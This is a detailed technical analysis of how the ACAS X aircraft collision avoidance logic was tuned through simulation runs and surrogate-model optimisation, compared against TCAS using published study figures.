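In one encounter from the first run, ACAS X issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The pilot would have heard contradictory instructions about every two seconds. *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* (Stroeve, 2025) describes the standard pilot model, which takes 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and 2.5 seconds to each later one. A simulated pilot would therefore have had little time to carry out any of these instructions.

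Holland and colleagues do not explain what caused the sequence, but one possible cause is that the system compares costs every second. If a climb and a descent are almost equally good, small errors in the measured altitudes can make first one and then the other look better. A high enough reversal cost keeps the system from switching each time. Suppose the opposite sense repeatedly appears better by 0.006 (an invented figure). The system would switch every time with a reversal cost of 0.004, but would keep its first advisory with a cost of 0.008.

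The engineers raised the reversal cost and put an infinite cost on every reversal after the first. The higher cost alone would have made reversals rarer, but it would have been the same for every reversal, because the table does not record how many have already occurred. TCAS has a similar limit, allowing one reversal when the encounter geometry requires it and another kind when two equipped aircraft choose the same sense at the same moment.

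The ban prevents a second reversal even when an intruder manoeuvres twice and reversing again may be the safest action. The aircraft has to apply the ban in flight, so the stored cost of a first reversal is still calculated as if the system could reverse again later. The system may therefore use its only reversal too readily.

In the ninth run, ACAS X issued 68% fewer reversals than TCAS according to the study's text, or 65% fewer according to its summary table. By either figure, reversals had fallen by more than 90% since the first run.

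### Crossings

The excess crossings caused some of the excess reversals. In many first-run encounters, ACAS X issued an advisory to cross the intruder's altitude, then reversed it when crossing no longer looked best. Discouraging poor crossings would therefore also have reduced reversals, and this effect cannot be separated from that of the higher reversal cost using the published totals.

Holland and colleagues say they tuned the logic to cross only when the aircraft were closing fast vertically, but do not name the costs they changed. The crossing cost and the near-ban on preventive advisories during a crossing could have helped. Both terms are in Asmar and Kochenderfer's cost table from the same year but not in the 2011 function.

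By the ninth run, ACAS X issued 53% fewer crossings than TCAS. Much of this reduction came from not alerting at all. ACAS X issued no alert in nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued a crossing, and in many of these the aircraft were passing at a safe horizontal distance. The system could avoid those advisories without a cost on crossings, because it only had to detect that there was little danger.

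### Too many climbs and descents

In the first three runs, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones. One would expect this from a cost function that assigns the same cost to every first advisory, because the logic then selects a descent over a level-off even when the descent is only slightly safer.

The engineers added the cost on changes of vertical rate, so that a descent had to reduce the risk enough to justify its larger change in rate. They also raised the general cost of an alert. Over the next six runs, level-offs and preventive advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents, and the overall alert rate stayed low. In the ninth run, ACAS X issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. Since the engineers made both changes, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The rate cost directly favours milder advisories, while the alert cost removes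 some alerts and delays others.

Holland and colleagues give no cost values, and their account is hard to reconcile with the published values. They raised the costs of alerts and reversals, yet both costs are lower in the 2013 table than in the 2011 table. If the tuning ended near the 2013 values (0.0025 for an alert), the first run must have used lower ones. Some of the 2011 tests used an alert cost of 0.001, which would fit.

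### Results after six runs

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported results in 2012 after six runs, apparently the first six of the nine. Their counts of encounters with an alert were:

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 ft vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
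| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |

The published figure for the reduction in alerts with ACAS X is 40%. The reduction calculated from the alert counts is 34% across all four encounter types and 40% without parallel approaches, so the published figure probably excludes parallel approaches. Encounters at 500 ft account for more than 70% of the net reduction outside parallel approaches.

The risk ratio was 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. The article gives the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% is the share of the risk that remained.

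The TCAS risk ratio of 8.96% is about two and a half times the 3.60% that Holland and colleagues reported a year later. Nobody was tuning TCAS, so the difference probably comes from changes in the test encounters or the simulation's assumptions. The fall in the ACAS X ratio from 4.80% to 1.48% therefore does not measure what the last three runs achieved. A safer measure is the reduction in risk relative to TCAS in the same evaluation, which grew from 46% to 59%, though the changed test conditions may have affected this too.

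The reduction in alerts at 500 ft also grew, from 56% to 67%. The reduction at 1,000 ft shrank from 78% to either 71% or 55%, depending on which of the later study's figures is right. The later changes may have worsened performance there, or the set of encounters may have changed.

### The ninth run

The table compares the first and ninth runs with TCAS. Where the 2013 study gives two figures, the one from its summary table is in brackets.

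| Measure | First run, compared with TCAS | Ninth run, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| Encounters with an alert | Lower | 50% (59%) lower |
| Disruptive alerts | Higher | 28% lower |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 68% (65%) fewer |
| Crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Complex advisory sequences | Not given | 98% fewer |
| Strengthenings | Not given | 6% more |

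The risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Induced NMACs fell by half, from 1.62% to 0.81%, and unresolved ones fell from 1.90% to 0.67%. The 1.90% is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would make the two TCAS figures add up to 3.60% and match the study's stated improvement of 66%.

Parallel approaches may also explain why the two figures for alerts differ. If the 59% excludes them, as the 40% in 2012 apparently did, adding the 2012 counts for parallel approaches would lower the reduction to 51%, close to the 50% in the text. Holland and colleagues do not say which encounters each figure covers. The choice makes a large difference, since Castle shows a reduction of only 30% for the same run in a count that includes parallel approaches, all military traffic and formation flights.

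For encounters at 1,000 ft, disruptive alerts fell by 76% and total alerts by 55% according to the text, but by 55% and 71% according to the table. It is unclear from the study which pair is correct.

The benefit also varied by airspace and operator. Alerts fell by 82% in Class A, the high-altitude airspace where airliners cruise, but by only 25% in Class D, which surrounds smaller airports with control towers. They fell by more than 60% for airlines and by 52% for business jets.

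ACAS X removed a larger share of mild alerts than of disruptive ones. Disruptive alerts fell by 28% and all alerts by 50% or 59%, so an encounter with an ACAS X alert was 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely to involve a disruptive alert as an encounter with a TCAS alert. Pilots would get fewer alerts of both kinds, but a larger share of them would require a climb or descent.

ACAS X had 6% more strengthenings than TCAS because its first advisories were milder. This was the only measure in the summary on which it did worse. The difference per alert was larger, with an ACAS X alert more than twice as likely as a TCAS alert to lead to a strengthening. This is probably in part because ACAS X no longer alerted in many easy encounters, so a higher proportion of its alerts came in difficult ones.

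### Whether tuning explains the gains

Holland and colleagues write that the improvements are "due exclusively to logic tuning". Both systems used the existing transponder-based surveillance, with the same sensor errors, so the results do not depend on the more precise satellite positions that ACAS X could use later.

The comparison with TCAS nevertheless reflects more than tuning, because ACAS X also differs in its computed table, its models of uncertain motion and its use of several weighted estimates of the aircraft's state. The first run had all these features and was already safer than TCAS, with fewer alerts. Tuning can therefore be credited with most of the improvement in reversals, crossings and disruptive alerts, where the first run was worse than TCAS. How much it contributed to safety is unclear, because the study gives a risk ratio only for the ninth run.

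The team also used the same collections of encounters to find faults and to measure the final result. Machine learning developers normally set some data aside for the final test, because a system can do well on the data used to tune it and worse on new data. The team could have done this by tuning on some terminal areas and testing on others, but reports no such test.

The risk of overfitting the logic to particular encounters was probably small. The engineers had only a few costs to adjust, 17 in the table published that year, and more than 100,000 recorded encounters. Alerts also fell by 43% to 67% in all fourteen terminal areas for which the study gives figures. Gains from a few unusual encounters would probably have varied more from place to place.

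ACAS X reduced alerts by 60% in more than 27,000 recorded encounters from the New York area. Holland and colleagues add that it created no new areas of frequent alerts, but the evidence for this is weak because the recordings included only encounters in which TCAS had alerted.

The risk ratio is less vulnerable to these problems because the team estimated it with the US airspace model and used a European model as a further check, though the study includes no separate results for the European model. The reported results depend on the standard pilot model. The team had yet to run tests with varied pilot responses, more comprehensive stress tests and further simulations with human pilots.

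Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that repeated tuning can build a simulation's assumptions into the design. If the final approval tests use the same assumptions, they cannot reveal the resulting bias. He cites the 2013 study as an example of designers tuning the cost function in response to simulation results.

Stroeve's evidence comes from later versions of the logic and concerns errors in measured altitude. The usual method simulates an encounter without these errors and then adds a random error to the final vertical separation. Stroeve included the errors during the simulation, where they could change which advisory the system issued. In encounters where aircraft turned but kept constant vertical rates, this raised the estimated probability of an NMAC by 63% for ACAS Xa and 5.6% for TCAS. In encounters with changes of vertical rate but no turns, the increases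 were 20% and 8%.

Stroeve suggests excessive fine-tuning as a possible cause, but he did not test this by comparing versions from before and after tuning. Before he added errors, ACAS Xa had a much lower risk than TCAS in these encounters, so even a small absolute increase would be a large percentage increase. This lower starting risk cannot fully explain the results for encounters where vertical rates changed, because sensor errors there also raised absolute risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS.

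## Automated search for cost settings

After six rounds of manual tuning, ACAS X still alerted in 37% more parallel approaches than TCAS, according to counts by Kochenderfer and colleagues. The separate table for these approaches, ACAS Xo, needed its own settings. Smith (2013) found them with a computer search in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*. By 2014, the FAA's programme was using the same kind of search for ACAS X in general.

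### Why parallel approaches are difficult

Airports land more aircraft per hour when two can approach parallel runways at the same time, and some of these runways are only 700 ft apart. When cloud or poor visibility keeps pilots from seeing each other, US rules require 4,300 ft between runways for independent approaches, or 3,000 ft if an extra controller watches a fast-updating radar. Smith hoped that a better collision avoidance system could make that controller unnecessary.

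TCAS was a poor basis for this. Between October 2010 and March 2011, parallel approaches accounted for 93% of the advisories recorded around San Francisco, 56% around Atlanta and 54% around Denver.

Many safe manoeuvres look like the start of a collision. An aircraft turning to line up with its runway points at the neighbouring approach path for a few seconds, and one that has just lined up may weave from side to side. A real mistake, which Smith calls a blunder, leaves little time. He calculated the time available for an alert as

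$$t_c = T - t_m$$

where $T$ is the time from the start of the blunder to the NMAC and $t_m$ is the time the other pilot needs to respond and climb or descend clear. With runways 3,000 ft apart, a pilot delay of 5 seconds and a climb at 2,500 ft/min, the worst case for an aircraft that veers off by 30° leaves about 9 seconds. The worst case for a steady turn of 3° per second also leaves about 9.

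Smith therefore judged each version of the logic by its risk ratio and its nuisance alert rate. The nuisance alert rate is the share of encounters with an alert, counting only encounters in which no NMAC would have occurred.

### From 46 settings to five

The logic had 46 design parameters, or settings, so trying every combination was impossible. With only ten values for each, five settings give 100,000 combinations and eight give 100 million. Each combination needs its own simulation and usually its own table. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015), a later MIT thesis, puts the time for one evaluation at about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes.

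Smith first picked eight settings that he expected to matter on parallel approaches. He then ran a screening study, which changes one setting at a time from several starting combinations. The effect of setting $j$ from a starting combination $x$ is

$$d_j(x) = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_j) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

where $f$ is a performance measure and $\Delta e_j$ is a change of size $\Delta$ in that setting alone. The mean of these effects shows how strongly the setting influences the measure. The standard deviation shows how much its influence depends on the other settings.

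| Setting | Range tested | Mean effect on risk | Mean effect on alerts | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert cost (lowered) | 0.015 to 0.003 | −0.064 | +0.305 | Yes |
| Cost of a slow "maintain" advisory (lowered) | 1 to 0.01 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Assumed horizontal acceleration of the intruder | 0 to 32 | −0.001 | +0.041 | No |
| Cycles | 0 to 5 | −0.068 | +0.437 | Yes |
| Horizontal conflict definition | 300 to 1,000 ft | −0.036 | +0.204 | Yes |
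| Vertical conflict definition | 0 to 500 ft | −0.024 | +0.567 | Yes |
| Slow-closure range | 1,500 to 3,000 | +0.037 | +0.074 | Yes |
| Slow-closure range rate | 0 to 500 | +0.019 | +0.013 | No |

"Cycles" is the number of seconds for which the logic may keep alerting once the aircraft are close horizontally. The two conflict definitions set how near the aircraft must come before the optimisation applies the cost of an NMAC. The slow-closure range is the distance at which the logic starts using vertical as well as horizontal information to estimate the time to a conflict. Of the five settings Smith kept, only the alert cost is strictly a cost.

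Tuning one setting at a time can mislead because the effect of changing a setting can vary widely. For cycles, the standard deviation of the effect on risk was 0.082, larger than the mean. Raising the slow-closure range increased risk on average in the screening study, but raising it around the settings that Smith eventually chose removed the last NMACs.

### Predicting the result of an untested setting

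The search began with 40 combinations of settings chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides the range of each setting into 40 intervals and uses each interval once, so the 40 runs tested 40 different values of the alert cost and of each conflict definition. A grid would have repeated a few values of each. Cycles takes only whole numbers, so its values had to repeat. Among the possible arrangements, Smith used one that keeps the combinations far apart.

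He simulated each combination in the same 100,000 encounters. He built them by pairing tracks from a library of about 140,000 radar tracks of aircraft landing in poor visibility and moving them onto two runways 3,000 ft apart. He made large deviations up to 1,000 times as likely as in the library and added several kinds of blunder, each in one of every hundred approaches. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in an NMAC.

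From the 40 results he built a surrogate model, a cheap formula that predicts the score of any combination without simulating it. He used Kriging, a method that geologists developed to estimate the amount of ore between drill holes. It assumes that similar settings give similar scores, with a correlation between two combinations $x$ and $x'$ of

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j \theta_j\,|x_j - x'_j|^{p_j}\Big)$$

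A large $\theta_j$ means that the score changes quickly with setting $j$, and $p_j$ controls how smoothly it changes. The computer chooses both to fit the results so far. The predicted score is then

$$\hat y(x) = \hat\mu + \psi^{T}\Psi^{-1}(y - \mathbf{1}\hat\mu)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average score, $y$ lists the measured scores, $\Psi$ holds the correlations among the tested combinations, and $\psi$ holds their correlations with the new combination.

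Suppose only one combination has been tested. It scored 0.009, the average score is 0.015, and its correlation with the new combination is 0.8. The predicted score for the new combination is then 0.015 + 0.8 × (0.009 − 0.015) = 0.0102. If the correlation were near zero, the prediction would be close to the average.

Kriging also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is zero at a tested combination and grows with distance from it. Smith used it to decide what to simulate next, by computing the expected improvement of each candidate:

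$$E[I(x)] = (y_{\min} - \hat y)\,\Phi(z) + \hat s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\min} - \hat y}{\hat s}$$

In this formula, $y_{\min}$ is the best (lowest) score so far, $\hat s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the normal distribution.

For example, suppose the best score so far is 0.0080. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.0078 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Candidate B has a worse predicted score, 0.0090, but a standard deviation of 0.0020. A has an 84% chance of beating the best score, compared with 31% for B. But B could turn out far better, so its expected improvement is 0.00040, compared with 0.00022 for A, and the search simulates B. Lepird warns that picking the candidate most likely to improve the score can keep a search near its current best and yield only slight gains.

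After each simulation, the computer refits the surrogate model and picks the next candidate. Smith repeated this 80 times, for 120 simulated combinations in all. At 20 minutes each, the 120 simulations would take 40 hours. A genetic algorithm, which produces new candidates from the better ones in the last generation, would need 5,000 simulations for 50 generations of 100 candidates, which would take about ten weeks.

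The 103rd combination had the best score, 0.0078. The 68th matched it to four decimal places with quite different settings, including an alert cost about a third higher and seven cycles instead of five. The designers could have used either, judging by these two measures.

### How many alerts one NMAC is worth

To rank the combinations, Smith merged the two measures into one score, which the search minimises:

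$$0.95 \times \text{risk ratio} + 0.05 \times \text{nuisance alert rate}$$

An NMAC counts as much in the score as about 1,310 encounters with a needless alert. The ratio of the weights is only 19 to 1, but the two measures have different denominators. One more NMAC adds 0.95 / 1,429 = 0.000665 to the score, while one more encounter with a needless alert adds 0.05 / 98,571 = 0.00000051.

This exchange rate holds only for Smith's encounters. If a share $f$ of the encounters would end in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system, the same weights make one NMAC equal to $19(1-f)/f$ needless alerts. When $f$ is 1 in 1,000, one NMAC equals about 19,000 needless alerts. An engineer who reuses the weights on more realistic traffic therefore changes the trade-off between NMACs and needless alerts.

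Smith repeated the search with five other pairs of weights. The exchange rates in the table follow from his encounter counts.

| Weight on risk ratio | Needless alerts equal to one NMAC | NMACs at the best setting | Nuisance alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 2,690 | 1 | 17.0% |
| 95% | 1,310 | 2 | 12.9% |
| 92.5% | 850 | 3 | 13.1% |
| 90% | 620 | 3 | 12.8% |
| 85% | 390 | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% | 280 | 8 | 10.3% |

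Smith judged that one fewer NMAC didn't justify the 17.0% increase, and that the small reductions at lower weights didn't justify the extra NMACs. He also had the combinations ranked by hand for overall performance and found that the 95% weighting agreed with the ranking, but he doesn't include the ranking in the thesis or say who made it. He therefore chose the weights partly for the results they gave, so they reflect his judgement more than an independent standard.

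The sweep also suggests that 120 simulations were not always enough to find the best combination. The combination from the 95% search scores better under the 97.5%, 92.5% and 90% weights than the combinations found using those weights. The 92.5% result is worse than the 95% result on both measures.

Chance may account for part of this. The 95% and 97.5% searches share one combination of settings: an alert cost of 0.0025, seven cycles, conflict definitions of 400 and 29 ft, and a slow-closure range of 1,500. It allowed two NMACs in one search and three in the other, presumably because the simulated sensor errors differed. A difference of one NMAC between two settings therefore means little. Smith's Kriging formula passes through every measured score, so it reproduces such differences even when they are due to chance.

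### The tuned settings and the definition of a conflict

Smith reports each setting's change from the standard logic, ACAS Xa, as a percentage. The standard values in the table are calculated from those percentages. The last three columns show the results when he returned one setting to its standard value and kept the other four at their tuned values.

| Setting | Standard | Tuned | NMACs | Nuisance alert rate | Encounters with a strengthening |
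|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tuned | – | – | 2 | 12.9% | 596 |
| Alert cost | 0.0025 | 0.0038 | 2 | 20.5% | 279 |
| Cycles | 3 | 5 | 10 | 10.7% | 171 |
| Horizontal conflict definition | 1,000 ft | 278 ft | 0 | 51.6% | 196 |
| Vertical conflict definition | 100 ft | 90 ft | 2 | 24.1% | 524 |
| Slow-closure range | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 70.9% | 6,665 |

Four of the changes reduced needless alerts. The increase in cycles added needless alerts but prevented eight NMACs. Smith did not simulate all five standard values together, so the total gain over the general table is unknown.

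The higher alert cost increased the number of encounters with a strengthening from 279 to 596, probably because it delayed some alerts. Strengthenings had no weight in the score, so the search did not penalize them.

The vertical conflict definition changed by only 10 ft, but returning it to 100 ft nearly doubled the nuisance alert rate. Elsewhere in the search, values from 28 to 91 ft gave identical results when the other settings were the same. This setting therefore changed the results in steps, although the search treated its effect as smooth. The steps probably come from the spacing of the table's altitude points. If the nearest points are at 0 and 100 ft, every definition between them covers only the point at 0 ft, and a definition of 100 ft also covers the next point. A definition of 0 ft may cover no points. Nine of the 80 later simulations used a value that rounds to 0 or 1 ft, and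 they let through between 24% and 54% of the NMACs.

The tuned distance thresholds for a conflict are smaller than those for an NMAC. The logic works to keep aircraft from coming within 278 ft horizontally and 90 ft vertically of each other, although the simulation still counts an NMAC at 500 ft and 100 ft. The smaller zone leads to fewer alerts for aircraft that will pass at a safe distance.

The costs in the table can't be read in the standard way, because the cost of 1 now applies to a different and rarer event than an NMAC. Under the standard reading, an alert cost of 0.0038 would make one NMAC equivalent to 263 alerts. That is about a fifth of the rate in Smith's score, but the two rates are not comparable.

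Changing the inner definition was legitimate only because the outer one, which sets the zone in which the simulation counts an NMAC, stayed fixed. If the search could have shrunk that zone, it could have improved the score without making any aircraft safer.

### Results against TCAS

Smith compared the tuned logic with TCAS in the encounters used for tuning and in two further sets generated by a statistical model of landing aircraft. One of these sets contained many blunders, and the other contained only sideways deviations.

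| Encounters | System | NMACs | Nuisance alert rate | Strengthenings | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning (1,429 NMACs without a system) | ACAS Xo | 2 | 12.9% | 596 | 236 |
| | TCAS | 7 | 35.8% | 1,562 | 2,283 |
| Generated, with blunders (877) | ACAS Xo | 1 | 2.2% | 158 | 27 |
| | TCAS | 2 | 13.3% | 111 | 224 |
| Generated, without blunders (156) | ACAS Xo | 3 | 4.2% | 107 | 38 |
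| | TCAS | 17 | 18.1% | 376 | 925 |

ACAS Xo did better than TCAS on every measure except strengthenings in the generated blunders, which were 42% more frequent. Smith considers this increase unimportant compared with the drop in needless alerts. That trade-off would violate the rule that ACAS X must match TCAS on all measures.

The two new sets are a stronger test than the manual tuning received, because Holland and colleagues do not report setting aside any encounters for a final check. Smith also simulated normal approaches with no blunders, varying the aircraft's distance apart, speed difference and navigation precision. The probability of an ACAS Xo alert reached about 6% with one kind of navigation and stayed at or below 3% with the others. For TCAS, it reached at least 30% with each of the three kinds of imperfect navigation.

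All these tests used runways 3,000 ft apart, except one small comparison. In that comparison, ACAS Xo alerted to aircraft at the same altitude within 2,125 ft in any direction, and TCAS within 1,375 ft. Smith attributes the wider zone to the spacing and the many blunders in the tuning encounters. On runways less than about 2,000 ft apart, two aircraft flying normal approaches side by side at the same height could trigger an alert. The settings therefore need further tuning for the closest runways.

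The nuisance alert rate also counts every advisory equally. In Smith's plots for aircraft on approaches 1,000 ft apart, TCAS began with a preventive advisory, while ACAS Xo was likely to begin with a climb or descent and to strengthen it soon after. Each remaining ACAS Xo alert may therefore be more likely to make a crew abandon the landing, a difference the score could not reflect.

ACAS Xo could not handle every blunder, despite the low number of NMACs. In the worst cases Smith had calculated earlier, it failed when the intruder veered off by more than 45° or turned at more than 2° per second. In the turn of 3° per second, it alerted after 10 seconds, one second too late, and the aircraft passed 63 ft apart vertically. A turn brings the aircraft together slowly at first, so the system has little to detect until little time is left.

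### A search with weekly corrections

The FAA extended this method to the main ACAS X logic. In slides from June 2014, Castle calls it supervised optimisation and shows two nested loops.

The inner loop runs without people:

1. The surrogate model picks a new combination of settings, such as the reversal cost, the strengthening cost, the cost of changing vertical rate and the assumed randomness of aircraft motion. This takes about 5 seconds.
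2. Dynamic programming computes the table in about 5 minutes.
3. A simulation measures how the table performs, which takes about 20 minutes.
4. The result goes back into the surrogate model.

The slide gives the whole cycle as about 20 minutes, so the steps may overlap or the figures may be rounded. At that pace, running the search nonstop for a week would test about 500 tables.

The outer loop takes a week. The computer identifies the best candidates so far, and analysts examine them in an interactive viewer alongside flight test results and results on safety and operational suitability. The analysts say which candidates they prefer, the programme revises the objective to match those preferences, and the search resumes.

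This differs from Smith's procedure, where each search kept its weights to the end. If the first weights lead to logic that the analysts dislike, they lose at most a week of computing. The simulations remain useful, because new weights change only how the measured results combine into a score. But because the weights can change between weeks, scores from one week to the next are comparable only if someone recalculates them with the same weights.

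### Turning choices into weights

People find it hard to state weights directly. Everyone agrees that an NMAC is worse than a needless alert, but many exchange rates between the two seem reasonable, and Lepird notes that the search can return drastically different logic depending on which one is chosen. Questions such as "Do you prefer design X or design Y?" are easier to answer, and preference elicitation infers the weights from the answers.

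Suppose each design has a list of measured results $x$, such as its risk ratio and its rates of alerts and reversals, all of which should be low. The simplest model assumes that the expert's dissatisfaction with a design is a weighted sum $w^{T}x$. If the expert prefers $x$ to $y$, then

$$w^{T}x < w^{T}y$$

Each answer rules out all the weights that would have led to the opposite choice.

Smith preferred a setting with 2 NMACs and a nuisance alert rate of 12.9% to two alternatives, and these choices bound how many needless alerts he would accept to prevent one NMAC. The first alternative had 1 NMAC and a rate of 17.0%, which is about 4,040 more needless alerts, so his limit was below 4,040. The second had 4 NMACs and a rate of 11.6%. It would have avoided about 1,280 alerts but added two NMACs, so his limit was above 640. In his score, any weight on the risk ratio between about 90.3% and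 98.3% fits both choices. That range includes his 95%, but also 92.5%. Narrowing it further would require comparing two settings whose ranking differs between those two weights.

With more measures, the experts' answers have to narrow down the possible weights in a space of more dimensions, and experts sometimes contradict themselves. One family of methods uses linear programming to find the weights that violate the answers least. Lepird points out that with these methods, an answer changes the estimated weights only if it conflicts with them, so most answers have no effect. It is also awkward to include what the designers already know, such as that NMACs matter most.

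Bayesian methods instead start with a probability for each possible set of weights and update it after every answer:

$$P(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(w) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid w)$$

In a simple example, two candidate weights for the risk ratio, 85% and 95%, seem equally likely at first, and an expert's answers match the true weight nine times out of ten. The expert chooses between a setting with 2 NMACs, which is better under the 95% weight, and one with 4, which is better under the 85% weight. If the expert picks the setting with 2 NMACs, the probability of the 95% weight rises from 50% to 90%. A second answer that supports the 95% weight raises it to about 99%, while one that supports the 85% weight returns it to 50%, so a later answer can offset a mistaken one.

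*Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) presents a method of this second kind. Lepird's thesis reports that it approached an expert's true preferences in fewer questions than existing methods. He then used it to include the preferences of aviation experts from several parts of the world in an optimisation of ACAS X, and reports that the resulting logic suited their aims better. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general framework that also alternates between asking about pairs of results and running new experiments.

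Designers could also avoid weights by computing the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other design beats on every measure, and letting people choose from it. Lepird explains that the number of designs needed to cover the frontier grows exponentially with the number of measures, which is impractical when each design takes 20 minutes to evaluate. He did compute a frontier for a smaller part of the system, the traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft before any advisory. It showed that the logic itself needed changing, which a search that returns only one best setting could easily have hidden. The change improved traffic alerts on every measure.

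### Decisions outside the search

Smith argues that experts could probably have guessed the direction of each of his five changes but not the right size. The table of single settings supports the point about size, since changing one definition by 10 ft had a large effect. He also claims that the search is much faster than a human designer and gives a better balance. That claim is untested, because he compared the tuned logic with TCAS and nobody tuned ACAS Xo by hand for comparison.

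People also chose which settings the search could vary and over what ranges. Smith left out 38 of the 46 settings before the first simulation, including the costs of reversals and strengthenings. In the final search, the permitted ranges excluded the standard values of cycles, the horizontal conflict definition and the slow-closure range. He gives no reason for these limits. The best setting was therefore the best only within the small region he had selected.

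Castle describes the change as a shift in human effort from writing pseudocode under TCAS to defining performance metrics under ACAS X. Preferences about results are easier to discuss than preferences about costs, because a pilot or controller can compare two alert rates without knowing how the table works. But the search optimizes only the measures in the score, according to their weights. A weighted sum also allows a large gain on one measure to offset a loss on another, whereas the requirement to match TCAS sets a separate limit for each. Analysts therefore have to check those limits themselves or add a heavy penalty to the score for breaking them.

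## Retuning after the 2013 flight test

After the 2013 flight test, the designers tuned ACAS X for two things that earlier runs had not allowed for: errors in altimeters, and more precise positions from satellite navigation. The run tuned for altimeter errors alerted in 20% more encounters than the version flown in the test. The next run alerted in fewer encounters than either. Castle's slides from June 2014 give the counts:

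| Version | Encounters with an alert | Share of the TCAS count |
|---|---|---|
| Run 9, flown in 2013 | 98,546 | 70% |
| Run 11, first tuned for altimeter bias | 118,576 | 85% |
| Run 12, without satellite positions | 94,035 | 67% |
| Run 12, with satellite positions | 86,115 | 61% |
| TCAS II Version 7.1 | 140,265 | 100% |

If the notes on Runs 11 and 12 were the wrong way round, the figures would suggest that allowing for altimeter error reduces alerts. Castle's talk supports the order shown here. Rosenkrans quotes him as calling Run 12 the first attempt at tuning with satellite positions, and reports a 30 to 40% reduction in alerts, which fits Run 12 (33% and 39%) but not Run 11 (15%). The chart leaves out Run 10, so part of the increase may have come from changes made in that run.

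### Allowing for altimeter error

A collision avoidance system compares the altitudes that two aircraft report. Each altimeter can have a bias, which is an error that stays nearly constant throughout an encounter. Because of these biases, two aircraft that appear to be 250 ft apart vertically may be 90 ft apart.

According to EUROCONTROL, the designers of TCAS allowed for altimeter errors when they calculated its target minimum separation. The published cost functions of ACAS X had no margin for these errors beyond the 100 ft limit.

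A hypothetical altimeter error shows why adding a margin leads to more alerts. Suppose two aircraft will pass with an apparent vertical separation of 250 ft, and their combined altimeter error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 ft. The true separation is below 100 ft in 6.7% of cases. An advisory that increases the apparent separation to 400 ft lowers this to 0.1%. The reduction of 6.6 percentage points easily justifies an alert cost of 0.0025. A logic that ignores altimeter error calculates no risk at either separation, so it does not alert.

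Allowing for the error adds alerts at moderate separations but removes few at small ones. When two aircraft appear to be at the same altitude, their calculated NMAC probability falls from 100% to 68%, which is still far more than is needed to justify an alert.

A constant altimeter error also reduces the value of waiting. A few more seconds of tracking can show whether an intruder is levelling off but cannot reveal the error, so the logic has to keep the extra margin however long it tracks the intruder.

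Castle's slides do not list the settings that the engineers changed for Run 11. Either a wider vertical conflict definition or a lower alert cost would have produced more separation and more alerts. The automated search could also have found such settings by itself once the simulations included altimeter errors when counting NMACs, because a logic that left only a small margin would then have scored worse.

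### Tuning for satellite positions

Run 12 was the first run tuned for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an aircraft regularly broadcasts its position from satellite navigation. Without ADS-B, the system interrogates the other aircraft's transponder and calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. It can measure the reply's direction only roughly, so it has difficulty predicting how far to one side the other aircraft will pass. ADS-B gives a better estimate, so the system can avoid alerting to aircraft that will pass at a safe horizontal distance.

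ADS-B data accounts for only part of the improvement in Run 12. With transponder replies alone, Run 12 alerted in 24,541 fewer encounters than Run 11, and adding ADS-B data removed another 7,920. If the Run 11 count also used only transponder replies, about three quarters of the reduction came from changes to the logic. Even without ADS-B, Run 12 alerted in 5% fewer encounters than Run 9, although Run 9 was not tuned for altimeter error.

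Fewer alerts did not lead to more NMACs when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. According to Castle's slides, Run 12 was safer than Run 11 in these encounters, but the slides claim only that it was safer than TCAS in encounters with an unequipped intruder. Rosenkrans reports that an NMAC was about 40 to 60% as likely with ACAS X as with TCAS. He also reports a claim that ACAS X would be 10 to 20 times better than TCAS at avoiding NMACs, which is inconsistent with these figures.

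EUROCONTROL later found evidence that ADS-B helps ACAS Xa avoid advisories between aircraft that would pass far apart horizontally. It counted advisories where this distance would be more than 1.2 nautical miles near airports, or more than 2 elsewhere. In recorded encounters between two equipped aircraft, where the intruder normally had ADS-B, ACAS Xa issued 85% fewer of these advisories than TCAS. Against unequipped intruders, which probably lacked ADS-B, it issued only 20% fewer.

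The logic still has to work without ADS-B. ACAS Xa checks the broadcast positions against its own interrogations, and if the two disagree or the broadcast quality is poor, it uses the interrogations. The designers therefore could not choose costs that worked well only with precise positions.

### The version standardised in 2018

Further runs followed until RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. RTCA's standard is DO-385, which its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published as ED-256. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results for ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 that the FAA presented to RTCA that year. This was probably the standardised version or close to it.

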